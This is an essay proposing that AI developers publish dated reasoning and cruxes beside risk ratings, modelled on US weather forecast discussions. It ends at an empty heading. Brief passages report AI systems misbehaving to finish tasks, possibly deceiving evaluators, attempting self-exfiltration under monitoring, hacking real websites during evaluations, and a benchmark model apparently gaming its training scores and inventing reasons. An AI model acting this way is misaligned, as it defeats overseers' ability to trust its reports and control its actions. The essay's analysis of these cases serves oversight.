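# Publishing the Reasoning Behind AI Risk Ratings: The Model of the Weather Forecast Discussion

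## Forecast discussions, AI risk ratings and the proposal to join them

A forecast discussion is a text that weather forecasters publish beside a forecast to explain how they reached it and what could make it wrong. They date each one and replace it as the forecast changes. Developers of the most capable AI systems publish short ratings that resemble forecasts, such as "very low" or "High", of the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe. Some support these ratings with very long documents. The question is whether developers should also publish a counterpart to the forecast discussion, a regular text that names the specific claims each rating depends on.

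Two short examples show the difference. The weather example is invented. The AI example comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026. The verdict is in Anthropic's words, and the text under it paraphrases the summary table at the front of the update.

| | Weather (invented) | AI (Anthropic, April 2026) |
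|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Tonight: rain likely, 70%. Low of 2°C. | "Very low, but higher than for previous models." |
| Text beside it | Moderate confidence. We raised the chance of rain from 50% this morning because the front has sped up. The forecast depends on the air near the ground staying above freezing until dawn. If the hill stations drop below 1°C before midnight, expect wet snow and a new forecast. | Anthropic does not believe that the model has dangerous, coherent goals, or that it deceives well enough to invalidate the evidence. The model has shown a willingness to misbehave in order to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic does not think this significantly raises the risk of seriously harmful actions. |

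Both texts give reasons, but readers of the weather text also learn what has changed since the morning, which assumption the forecast depends on and which thermometers to watch. In the AI text, readers can find what the company believes but not what to watch.

### Ratings, reports and cruxes

A risk rating is a short verdict on how dangerous a model or a company's activity is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised one such rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. That rating covers the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is roughly the risk of models doing serious damage by acting against their developers' intentions. A rating is usually based on a threat model, which describes a route by which an AI system could contribute to serious harm. In the threat model for Anthropic's rating, an AI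 model with wide access to an organisation's computers tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

Three kinds of document can contain a risk rating or the material for one. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Not every model has a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticises OpenAI for not publishing one for GPT-4.1, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven.

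A risk report sets out a developer's evidence and reasoning about the catastrophic risk its systems pose. Anthropic (2026) promised one every three to six months when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing such risks. The reports were to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

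A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that wanted to let a model write code unsupervised overnight might argue that the model will not plant flaws in the code and that reviewers would catch any it did plant. Safety cases and risk reports place the burden of proof differently. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* discusses the objection that developers should carry this burden because, when evidence is thin, a finding of "no compelling evidence for risks" sounds like permission to go ahead.

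The last term, crux, matters most for the proposal. A crux is a claim or future observation that would change the rating if it turned out differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August issue, begins its argument on misalignment with a good candidate, the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means roughly that they are bad at hiding what they are doing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out that by Anthropic's account many of the other claims fail if this one is false.

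### Evidence, reasoning and what would change the verdict

A developer can be open about its evidence, its reasoning from the evidence to the rating, or its cruxes without being open about the other two. A small test in the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a developer's openness about the three can differ.

Anthropic wanted to know whether any of the practice tasks it uses in training might reward a model for seeking power or resources. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about each task and asked it to score that danger out of 100. The scoring repeatedly failed on 0.3% of the tasks, and none of the rest scored above 18. Staff manually reviewed the tasks that couldn't be scored and all those that scored above 5, and found nothing concerning. This is fairly detailed evidence, although an outsider may question asking a model to grade the tasks used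 to train it.

The reasoning is elsewhere in the document. Anthropic rates the background risk that the model learned to seek power as "relatively low", because the tasks seem unlikely to reward power-seeking. It uses that rating to help judge whether the model would attempt harm at all, and separately judges whether an attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security. It then applies both judgements to six specific routes to harm and rates the risk "very low".

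The report leaves out the crux, which is the score at which Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion. Readers cannot tell whether a single task at 40 would have been enough or whether it would have taken dozens at 90. Anthropic admits that it has no crisp definition to check its tasks against, which may be why it set no threshold. A one-paragraph section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment" says that a model's alignment is very sensitive to the details of its final training, so the findings may not carry over to similar later models. Anthropic adds that it will probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusions. This is a sensible reason to repeat the analysis, but the section contains no observation that a reader could look out for.

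Publishing more evidence would not fill the gap by itself. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read the biological-risk tests OpenAI published for its model o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted whether OpenAI could tell either.

### The proposal

Beside each risk rating, the developer publishes a dated text. It updates the text on a fixed schedule, and also after surprises, such as a security incident or a test result far from what it expected. In every issue it states what has changed since the last one, which claims the rating rests on, and what observation would move the rating. An issue to go with the April 2026 rating might have read like this (the wording and the cruxes are invented):

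> We rate the risk very low, but it has risen since February. The new model is much better at software and hacking, and it works with less supervision. We also found errors in our training and monitoring. The rating depends on our belief that the model cannot keep a harmful plan hidden over weeks of work. We would raise it to "low" if we found one case of sustained deception in ordinary use that our monitors had missed.

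Anthropic already does part of this. It has a schedule, and in the August report it numbers its claims and includes a section on how it could be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But the report only covers events up to July 15, a month before publication, which thezvi considers a long lag at the current pace of development. The wording of the ratings also changes, so a reader can see that a risk went up but not by how much. For much the same threat, Anthropic wrote "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, and "low" in August.

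No published proposal appears to use the weather office as a model for AI developers, so the analogy still needs testing, but there are related proposals. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence on three matters: what internal incidents reveal about a model's alignment, whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Transformer wants companies to publish projections of risk for the coming months and years. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes professional forecasters, whose predictions on AI risk tend to come with "a lot of vertically stacked arguments". Listing arguments for and against is a form of reasoning, but it doesn't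 show which argument, if removed, would lower the forecast.

### Four questions for the cases

Other fields have published the reasoning behind their verdicts for a long time, and their experience bears on four questions.

Transformer's case for openness depends on the narrative reaching outside experts who can spot a flawed test, as well as biosecurity specialists and officials who need to hear early about a model that could help with weapons. Few of them may read a 186-page report. Even Mowshowitz, who routinely reads these documents and is glad to have them, found the August issue hard to get through.

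The narrative also has to name the real sources of uncertainty, which a long list of caveats may not do. Anthropic named one when it revised its policy in February 2026 and described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. A one-word rating would hide this uncertainty. The opposite failure is performative transparency, which is disclosure that looks open but gives readers little they can use or check. Mowshowitz suspects a mild form of it in the August report, where he finds that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection and then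 leaves its conclusion unchanged.

Forecasters also compare past forecasts, or the confidence they stated, with what happened, which they call verification. A claim can be verified if it has a date and a measurable outcome, but a statement like "We believe the risk is low" can't be, at least not within any useful time.

Publishing their reasoning can make people think harder about it. Anthropic found that an early version of a risk report, in May 2025, helped its own understanding as well as the public's. But people who know that customers, regulators and rivals will read their reasoning may start to tailor it to them. Strategic transparency means choosing what to disclose, or how to reason on the record, for its effect on the audience, and it need not involve false statements. Outside reviewers can face this pressure too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in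 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they knew about this right when they wrote the review.

### The main disanalogy

Weather forecasts can be checked against the weather every day, but AI catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so ratings of their risk can seldom if ever be checked this way. The public agency that issues and verifies weather forecasts gains nothing from good weather, whereas the companies that rate AI risk sell the product they are rating. Any lesson from meteorology has to hold despite both differences.

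Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and "low" means 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% if the first rating were right and about 90% if the second were. Because catastrophes would be so rare under both ratings, a decade without one would barely favour either rating over the other, although the risks differ tenfold. A rain forecaster's error is easier to detect. If the forecaster keeps giving a 10% chance of rain when the true chance is 30%, about thirty of a hundred such days will be wet instead of ten.

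Past data are of little help in rating AI risks. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set of cases that statisticians call a reference class. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction or similar disaster from AI has no such class, though it treats this as a matter of degree, since choosing a class always involves some intuition. Meteorologists face a milder version of the problem. The blog Weather or Not explains that machine-learning tools for severe storm outlooks have fewer past examples to learn from the more unusual the situation is, and concludes that the forecaster must still reason about the weather and discuss that reasoning. If so, rarity makes an AI rating harder to verify and the written reasoning more necessary, because readers have little else to go on.

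The conflict of interest has no such upside. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its models was low in July 2026, but METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that writes its own forecast discussion also chooses which cruxes to name, and can pick ones that are unlikely ever to come up.

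Still, events can show that the claims behind a rating are wrong long before any catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that if Mythos Preview tried and failed to copy itself out of the company's systems, monitoring would probably catch the attempt. No real attempt is known, so that judgment has not been tested. A related assumption, that the company notices when its models misbehave, was tested that summer. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, thezvi recounts, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after trouble at OpenAI. No catastrophe followed, so the rating itself could not be marked right or wrong, but a dated claim such as "we would notice within a week" could have been.

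## The local weather forecast discussion in the United States

Each of the 122 local offices of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, writes an Area Forecast Discussion for its own area. These discussions are probably the closest existing model for what a developer might publish alongside a risk rating. Freitag, Bugbee and colleagues (2020) estimate that each office issues about four a day. For their paper, *Meteorological Event Identification Using National Weather Service Forecast Discussions*, they collected more than two million discussions from 2007 to 2017.

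### From office memo to public web page

Forecasters first wrote discussions for one another. *Meteorological Discussions and Forecast Coordination* (1994), a chapter of the National Weather Service's operations manual, describes two kinds. The main forecast offices wrote a State Forecast Discussion to explain their decisions to neighbouring offices and national centres. Smaller offices that had begun to prepare their own forecasts sent an Area Forecast Discussion to their parent office. If they wrote it before the forecast went out, the agency wanted it early enough for the parent office to check the reasoning and raise any problem while the forecast could still be changed.

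The agency thought these texts were too technical for the general public, and the capital letters and station codes make the manual's examples hard to read. But the reasoning is often simple. At 9 a.m. on January 3, 1993, a forecaster in Houston explained a change to the forecast by noting that one station had already reached 69°F. The forecaster wrote, "I will raise the inland highs to the mid 70s."

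The public gained access gradually. In the National Weather Association's *Ideal hazardous weather messaging*, a forecaster recalls when discussions were internal and the public never saw them. By about 2000 weather enthusiasts could find them in online databases, and Vasquez's *Reading a NWS area forecast discussion* (2000) is a line-by-line guide to what he called "a glimpse into the mind of the duty forecaster". One discussion he explains opens with a "dilemma du jour", whether Tuesday night's weather deserves a headline. By 2004 the northern Indiana office counted the discussion among its most popular products. The office added, on an introductory web page, the National Weather Service's *Area Forecast Discussion*, that forecasters were now being encouraged to use fewer abbreviations.

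### What the rules require

The National Weather Service's *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (2020), the August 2020 edition of its Instruction 10-503, requires every office to issue a discussion at least twice a day, at around the same time as the public forecast it explains. Offices should issue additional discussions when they change the forecast or when local weather is developing fast. A discussion stays valid until the next complete one replaces it.

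Forecasters should emphasise ten things, here in shortened form:

- the most significant weather of the next seven days
- the "forecast problem" of the day and how they solved it
- their confidence, with any probabilities that the agency's other products lack
- the reasons for watches, warnings and advisories
- where the computer models differ, which one looks most correct, and why
- the reasons for departing from automated model output
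- the reasons for significant changes since the last forecast
- the expected timing of events, and how uncertain it is
- a brief overview of the large-scale weather
- after a partial update, a check that the whole text is still consistent

The National Weather Service's *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (2012) contains the same list almost word for word, so the list stayed nearly unchanged for at least eight years while the models and the readership changed. Both editions also prohibit editorial comments.

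Most of these points would apply to AI risk with small changes of wording. A developer could explain why it discounted a worrying test result, much as forecasters explain why they override a model. But the ten points don't require forecasters to state what observation would change the forecast, which is the proposal's main request of AI developers. Forecasters also don't have to report how the previous forecast turned out.

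### How forecasters write one

A forecaster starts with several computer models that simulate the atmosphere from recent measurements. Some centres also run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts. The models rarely agree on everything, so the forecaster has to decide which to trust. One way is to check them against current weather. Early on August 8, 2003, a forecaster in Hastings, Nebraska, compared one model's winds at about 18,000 feet with measurements from wind profilers, radars that point straight up. The forecaster reported in the discussion that the model had made a disturbance to the west too strong.

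In *Tracking NWS Area Forecast Discussions*, van de Kamp and Grant searched a year of discussions for the word "profiler" to learn whether forecasters used the instrument. They found the word in 1,882 discussions from 79 offices, and 338 of the uses they counted involved checking a model's winds. They could learn this because forecasters had already written down their reasons. CIRA's *Satellite Mentions in NWS Area Forecast Discussions* now does much the same for satellite data, with a collection that grows every day. Outsiders could study AI developers in this way too, but they would need many short, regular texts. They could then count, for instance, how often a company cites its monitoring of real use and how often it cites laboratory tests.

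In one paragraph of its discussion for Christmas Eve 2024, the Boston office explained why its forecaster had overruled most of the models. Light snow was due to end by early afternoon. Skies usually clear quickly in the west winds that follow, and most models predicted that they would. But satellite images showed low cloud stretching from western New York to western North Dakota, where a layer of sinking air was holding moisture near the ground. In the National Weather Service's *Area Forecast Discussion* (2024), the forecaster, who signed as Loconto, predicted slower clearing than most models did, and added that the cloud would need watching during the day because it would affect temperatures.

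In 1994 the agency told forecasters that they didn't have to describe a model's forecast at length if they accepted it with little change. The discussion was mainly for explaining where human judgement had added something. A risk report that followed the same principle would briefly cover the tests that came out as expected and give most of its space to the ones that staff had argued about.

Forecasters also have to coordinate with neighbouring offices, since a forecast that jumps from rain to sunshine at a county line looks absurd. Under the 2020 instruction, adjacent offices should make their forecasts as uniform as possible, and the discussion should express the consensus they reach. This gives each office a reason to test its view against another's. It may also hide disagreement, because an office that gave way can publish the agreed forecast without mentioning its objections. AI developers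 don't have to coordinate in this way, so two companies can rate similar models differently without explaining why.

Confidence is the hardest part to standardise. In its aviation and marine sections, the Boston office defines low confidence as less than 30 percent, moderate as 30 to 60 percent and high as above 60 percent. A "high confidence" forecast can therefore have a nearly 40 percent chance of being wrong, which may surprise readers, but they can look up the scale. The main discussion uses the same terms without defining them.

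### A discussion from December 2025

The National Weather Service's Boston office published an *Area Forecast Discussion* (2025) for the week of Christmas at 6 a.m. on Monday, December 22, 2025. It opens with a 34-word section headed "What has changed", followed by four passages of reasoning. In the opening section, the office reported no significant changes. It still expected one to three inches of snow on Tuesday. It had become more confident that the weather would be cold from Friday, but no more confident about what precipitation, if any, would fall.

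| Period | Forecast | Reason | Source of uncertainty | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wind easing; highs from the upper 20s to the lower 30s °F | High pressure is moving in, and the air about half a mile up is at −10 to −12°C | None given | Monday's readings (implied) |
| Tuesday | 1 to 3 inches of snow north and west of Interstate 95; an inch or less toward the south coast | Most of the air above the ground will stay below freezing, but the storm is weak | Air close to the ground near the south coast may be warm enough for rain | Temperatures near the coast on Tuesday afternoon (implied) |
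| Wednesday and Thursday | Mostly dry, 30s to lower 40s °F; a few snow showers possible near the coast | High pressure is building from the west | A storm may linger offshore | Where that storm goes (implied) |
| Friday into the weekend | Cold, with snow, ice or rain possible | Models increasingly agree that cold air will sink south from Canada | Models disagree widely on when and where anything will fall | How much cold air arrives, and how deep it is (stated) |

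The passage on Tuesday's snow has the most complete reasoning. The office expects the storm to drop the equivalent of 0.15 to 0.3 inches of water. As a rule of thumb, an inch of water makes about ten inches of snow, so this would make 1.5 to 3 inches, close to the forecast. Snowfall should be light because the air isn't rising strongly through the layer where snowflakes grow best. Even inland, afternoon temperatures may rise slightly above freezing, so less snow may settle on roads. A reader who knows a little meteorology can follow each step and object to any of them. If the storm carried twice as much water, for example, the forecast snow total would be too low even if the reasoning about temperature was sound.

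The office also specifies fairly precisely where its forecast is uncertain. South of a line through Providence, Taunton and Plymouth, snow may mix with rain, and the south coast and Cape Cod may see all rain. Readers can therefore tell whether the uncertainty affects them, as it does in Plymouth but not in Worcester. AI risk reports seldom divide their uncertainty this way, though a developer could do it by customer, type of deployment or the amount of access a model has.

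The weekend passage is closer to the situation of AI developers, because the office knows much less about the weekend. The forecaster treats temperature and precipitation separately, where a single confidence rating would have merged them. The models had moved slightly toward a cold weekend, so the forecaster kept temperatures low. They still disagreed about rain and snow, so the forecaster named three possibilities and explained that the outcome would depend on the depth and amount of cold air. This is a crux in the sense used here, and the only one the office states outright. The text is slightly inconsistent, because the airport outlook lists rain as likely on Friday, with a chance of snow, while the main discussion doesn't favour any of the three possibilities.

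The forecast for Tuesday gives amounts, places and a deadline, so anyone with a ruler could have checked it by Wednesday morning. The weekend forecast is much harder to prove wrong, since snow, ice, rain and perhaps even a dry weekend would all fit "potential". Winds at sea had dropped below gale force before the office published, and forecasters had replaced their gale warnings with milder advisories. Snowfall measurements show whether Tuesday's forecast was right, but the rules don't require the office to revisit it in a later discussion. An AI developer that copied the format faithfully could have the same weakness.

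### The move to key messages

The layout of the Boston text was a week old. Until December 2025 the offices in the eastern United States generally arranged their discussions by time, from the next few hours to the end of the week. The National Weather Service (2025) then announced that its Albany office would organise its discussion around one to five "key messages" about the weather's impacts. Albany and Boston changed on December 15, Binghamton on December 18, Portland, Maine, on January 6, 2026, Buffalo on January 8, Raleigh on January 12 and Charleston, West Virginia, on January 13.

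The offices said, in almost the same words, that they wanted to put impacts first, streamline their communication and stop repeating themselves. None of the notices mentions technical reasoning. LehighValleyNews.com's *National Weather Service to revamp forecast discussions with impacts-first format* (2025), which covered the change at the Philadelphia office, reported that the discussions would still include reasoning and uncertainty but organise them differently. The aim was to reach a broader audience while still serving the meteorologists, emergency managers and journalists who use the text.

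The two Boston discussions allow a rough comparison. The 2024 discussion began with a synopsis, then covered the near, short and long term, each with its own key messages and explanation. The 2025 discussion began with what had changed, then listed four key messages for the whole week and explained them in turn. The aviation, marine and hazard sections stayed at the end. Excluding those sections, the 2025 text is about a third shorter. It still has plenty of technical reasoning, including the passage on where snowflakes grow, but nothing like the passage in which Loconto disputes the models' cloud forecasts.

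One pair of discussions can't show that the format caused this, because the weather and the forecasters were also different. But the format could plausibly leave out useful reasoning. How fast the cloud will clear has little impact on anyone, so it may not get a key message, and a forecaster who writes only under key messages then has nowhere to explain it. Boston's forecasters avoided this problem in December 2025 by giving even minor changes a key message. Their first was that a chilly day would become less windy.

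There is little evidence from readers. In *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* (Main, 2026), a forecaster at Albany asks fire-weather specialists whether they would mind losing their separate section of the discussion, because key messages could cover fire risk along with everything else. The fire-weather forecast, a different product, would keep all the information. Main also says that Albany's forecasters used to revise the forecast for the next 12 hours or so every four hours, and now do so only if it is significantly off track. They are supposed to spend more effort on the range of possible outcomes and less on a single best guess.

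A forecast discussion can include key messages and still explain the reasoning. The National Weather Service's *Guidelines for Inclusion of Additional Sections Within the Area Forecast Discussion Product* (2023) already required key messages in the agency's Central Region. Forecasters should keep the messages short enough to read aloud in 30 seconds, then give the scientific reasoning for a range of scenarios. They should also limit words such as "possible" and "likely" unless they attach a number. A model example from Kansas City gives a chance of weekend rain above 70 percent and a risk of widespread flooding below 10 percent. Boston's "likely" snow in December 2025 and a rating of "very low" catastrophic risk both fall short of that standard because they lack numbers.

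The new layout is attractive for AI developers because their reports already cover one threat at a time. With a page of key messages at the front of a 186-page report, most readers could skip the rest. The useful part of Boston's version is the paragraph on what has changed, which a busy official could read in ten seconds. If developers adopted only the key messages, they would publish little more than a rating.

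### Testing whether a language model can write one

Forecast discussions have a recognisable style, and language models are good at imitating styles. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they imitate this one. It pairs each of 7,732 discussions that 13 offices published between January and April 2026 with a forecast from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather system, and asks models to write the discussion from the forecast data. *SynopticBench* (2026) uses the same public archive to test models that can also process images.

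Singh and colleagues score the results in three ways:

- **Met-Align** is the percentage of the two- and three-digit numbers in the human text that also occur in the model's text.
- **Style-Align** takes eleven technical words, such as "trough", "ridge" and "vorticity", and measures what share of those in the human text the model also uses.
- **Input-Grounding** averages three checks against the weather data: whether any number in the text is close to the forecast temperature, whether the right wind direction appears, and whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure.

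They then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote four versions of each discussion, a formula scored them, and the training made high-scoring text more likely. They tested the model on 1,033 discussions from the offices in Boston and in Morristown, Tennessee, which they had left out of the training. Its Style-Align score rose from 0.318 to 0.619 and its Input-Grounding score from 0.881 to 0.940. Met-Align stayed at about 14 percent, so if a forecaster's text contained 40 different numbers, the model would match five or six of them. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the input, which covers a single moment, whereas a forecaster writes about a whole week.

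The gain in style is less impressive than it looks because the training formula gave points for section headings and technical vocabulary, and Style-Align then measured that vocabulary. A page that only listed the eleven words would get a perfect score. The temperature check is also easy to pass, since a wind speed of 30 miles an hour counts as a match for a temperature of 30°F. Singh and colleagues say the model may have learned to mention many temperatures so that one would be close enough.

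Their own example, from Louisville, shows what the scores can miss. The model was given a list of values forecast for one station, such as a temperature of 68.2°F and a southwest wind. It wrote in its reasoning that a storm over the Ozarks would approach but bring little moisture. A forecaster might write the same, and the human discussion for that day did mention a weak, dry boundary and a few sprinkles. But the list has no field for a storm hundreds of miles away. The model may have invented the storm or reproduced it from its training data, since Louisville wasn't one of the two offices left out of the training. Either way, the storm can't have been the reason for the forecast.

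Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small open models, and larger ones would almost certainly write better discussions. But better writing wouldn't solve the problem that the model had no forecasting choices to explain. It had one forecast, with no rival forecast models to choose between, no earlier issue to revise and no satellite picture to compare with the data. It could still produce the sentences in which a forecaster explains such choices. None of the three scores would reveal this, and no working forecaster evaluated the texts.

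Singh and colleagues see their system as a tool that drafts discussions for a meteorologist to check, and they expect forecasters to become editors over time. That could save effort, but a discussion is valuable partly because writing it makes the forecaster settle on reasons before publishing. An editor who receives a fluent draft may accept reasons that merely sound right. A forecaster could at least catch the storm over the Ozarks by looking at a weather map. Outside readers of an AI developer's risk report often can't see the evidence behind it, so they would find it much harder to tell whether the stated reasons were the ones that led to the rating.

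## Who reads the narrative beside a severe storm rating

The Convective Outlook includes a risk rating, unlike the forecasts that local forecast discussions explain. It comes from the Storm Prediction Center, the part of the National Weather Service that forecasts severe thunderstorms across the country. For each threat, the center publishes a five-step rating, a set of probabilities and a written discussion. Researchers have questioned forecasters, emergency managers, broadcasters and the public about the outlook for more than a decade, so there is some evidence on which of the three each group uses.

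The ratings, from lowest to highest, are marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high. According to the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks*, forecasters use "slight" or above somewhere in the country on about 200 days a year, "moderate" or above on about 14, and "high" on two or three. The probabilities give the chance of a tornado, damaging wind or large hail within 25 miles of any point, and a published table converts them into ratings. A 5% chance of a tornado normally means "slight", and a 15% chance means "enhanced". The discussion opens with a short summary of the places, times and hazards, then explains the meteorology region by region in technical language for experts.

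### What professionals turn to

The most direct comparison of the three forms is a very small study, *The Role of Storm Prediction Center Products in Decision Making*, by Stough, Leitman and colleagues. They interviewed three National Weather Service forecasters, three emergency managers and three television meteorologists in central Oklahoma. They asked each person what was most useful in three of the center's products: the outlook, a shorter-term discussion of developing storms, and the severe weather watch. Each group of three could therefore name an element up to nine times.

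| Group | Discussion text | Graphics | Probabilities | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service forecasters | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency managers | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Television meteorologists | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The forecasters clearly preferred the text. Emergency managers named graphics once more than text, and television meteorologists named text once more than graphics. With three people in each group, one person's answer about one product could produce either gap. The counts only partly support the statement in Stough and colleagues' abstract that these two groups tended to favour graphics in comparison. One interviewee had no time for so much detail and said, "that's why we kind of rely on pictures". Three of the nine asked for simpler words and fewer acronyms. Central Oklahoma also has a lot of severe weather, and the researchers expected people in quieter regions to use the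 text less.

Much larger surveys cover emergency managers, the local officials who prepare for disasters and coordinate the response. The University of Oklahoma regularly surveys them nationwide in a project called WxEM (Extreme Weather and Emergency Management). About 720 people completed the first survey, in 2022, and 444 completed the second. *Starting the Conversation* (Wanless, Stormer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of respondents used the Convective Outlook in the first survey and 100% in the second. The respondents had volunteered for a panel on extreme weather, so the share among all emergency managers is probably lower.

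The second survey also included a question on which parts of the outlook people use. The WxEM Project's *Highlights from Wave 2* lists the options as the rating, the probabilities and the text. But the 91% and 100% are for the outlook as a whole, so an emergency manager who glances at the coloured map counts the same as one who reads the whole discussion. Probabilities, at least, seem to be widely used. In the project's later *Wave 6* survey of more than 230 emergency managers, only seven people answered the follow-up question for those who don't use probabilities from the National Weather Service.

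Emergency managers' needs also change as a storm approaches. In *The Extreme Weather and Emergency Management Survey*, Wanless, Stormer and colleagues asked them to choose the most important kind of information at five points before a storm. Three days ahead, 35% chose the chance of the storm happening and 33% chose its location. Four hours ahead, the most common choice was severity, at 36%. The six options were location, timing, chance, severity, impacts and protective action. Respondents could not choose the reasons for the forecast or the forecaster's confidence in it, so the survey could not have revealed a demand for either.

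Interviews hint at such a demand. Jolley, Meister and colleagues, in *Identifying the Information Preferences of Emergency Managers During Fire Weather Events*, showed forecast graphics to emergency managers in the southwestern United States. One asked about the boundary between two levels of fire risk on a map: "how exact is that margin?" The forecaster could explain in two sentences how exact the boundary is, which the map can't show.

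Emergency managers often act on the rating. *The Impact of the Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlooks and Watches* describes a survey in which they preferred to wait for an "enhanced" risk before preparing for severe weather. They tended to base their costlier decisions on the outlook issued a day ahead. The wording of the ratings therefore matters, because a plan that starts at "enhanced" will start at that rating regardless of what is in the discussion.

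### What the public makes of words and numbers

Until 2014 the center used three ratings: slight, moderate and high. Emergency managers wanted more detail at the lower end but didn't want "moderate" or "high" to change, because their plans depended on those two ratings. The center added "marginal" at the bottom and split "slight" in two. It meant to call the upper half "enhanced slight", but technical limits forced it to shorten the name to "enhanced", so a rating called "enhanced" ranks below "moderate".

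Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Colorful Language*, asked 3,006 American adults in 2019 to put the five words in order of risk. Only 6.8% gave the official order, compared with about 0.8% expected from random guessing. The most common answer, given by 16.8%, was slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high, which swaps marginal with slight and enhanced with moderate. More than 60% correctly ranked "high" as the greatest risk. People who were better with numbers did better, but even in the most numerate group the estimated chance of a correct order was only 16%.

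The test was somewhat harsher than real life. Respondents saw the words without the map, where the colours form rings around the area of greatest risk and help readers work out the order. There was also no "don't know" option, so a random order was recorded for people who skipped the task. But people often get the words without the map, in a text message or on the radio. Respondents did only a little better with the colours alone. 11.7% put them in the official order, and a larger group put red above magenta, the colour for "high".

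The obvious remedy is to add numbers. Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues tested this on 3,000 adults in 2020 in *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*. They asked each person to imagine that it was 8 a.m. on a Saturday and they had just received a tornado forecast for that evening. Each person saw one of 15 phrases, such as "a slight risk" or "a level 2 of 5 risk", and rated their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives the median rating for each phrase.

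| Form of the forecast | Slight, level 2 or 5% | Enhanced, level 3 or 15% | Moderate, level 4 or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 50 | over 60 | 50 |
| Level only | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage only | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and level | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

With the words alone, people were no more worried by a moderate risk than by a slight one. With levels or percentages alone, their concern rose with the risk. But when the word and the level appeared together, "an enhanced risk (level 3 of 5)" worried people much more than "a moderate risk (level 4 of 5)", although the numbers showed which was worse. Respondents seem to have relied on the word and paid little attention to the number. An AI developer that attached a probability to an unclear word might have the same problem.

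Percentages can also make a serious risk seem small. A 30% chance of a tornado produced a median concern of 50, compared with 80 for the equivalent rating, "level 4 of 5". Yet 30% is extraordinarily high, since the normal daily chance peaks slightly above 2% even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country. The Storm Prediction Center tells readers to take a 15% chance seriously "even though the number seems low". Percentages need a sentence of context, and a discussion is a natural place for it.

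People's preferences don't settle the matter either. *Communicating probability information in hurricane forecasts* examines Twitter messages that the National Hurricane Center, local forecast offices and television forecasters sent before Hurricanes Harvey, Irma, Maria and Florence. Nearly all of the probability statements used words, and few of those had a qualifier such as "low" or "high". The researchers then surveyed a representative sample of American adults, who generally wanted words and numbers together and, on average, judged a forecast more reliable if it included a numerical probability.

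People like the combination of words and numbers, but in the tornado experiment the combination didn't correct the misordering. The two findings are compatible because the misordering came from particular words whose order isn't obvious. Clearer words might combine well with numbers. But perceived reliability is a poor guide for designing a rating, since a made-up number could raise it too.

However, clearer words are hard to find. *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms* coded 8,900 tweets from local forecast offices and used two public surveys to test how people understood the most common expressions. People agreed more on the meaning of qualified phrases than on words with no qualifier, but their interpretations of both varied widely.

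In the WxEM Project's *Highlights from the Enrollment Survey*, emergency managers thought that numbered levels would be clearer than the current words, both for themselves and for the public. But the question was leading, because the researchers first told respondents that many people wrongly rank "enhanced" above "moderate", and then asked whether a change would help.

### Whether anyone acts on the discussion

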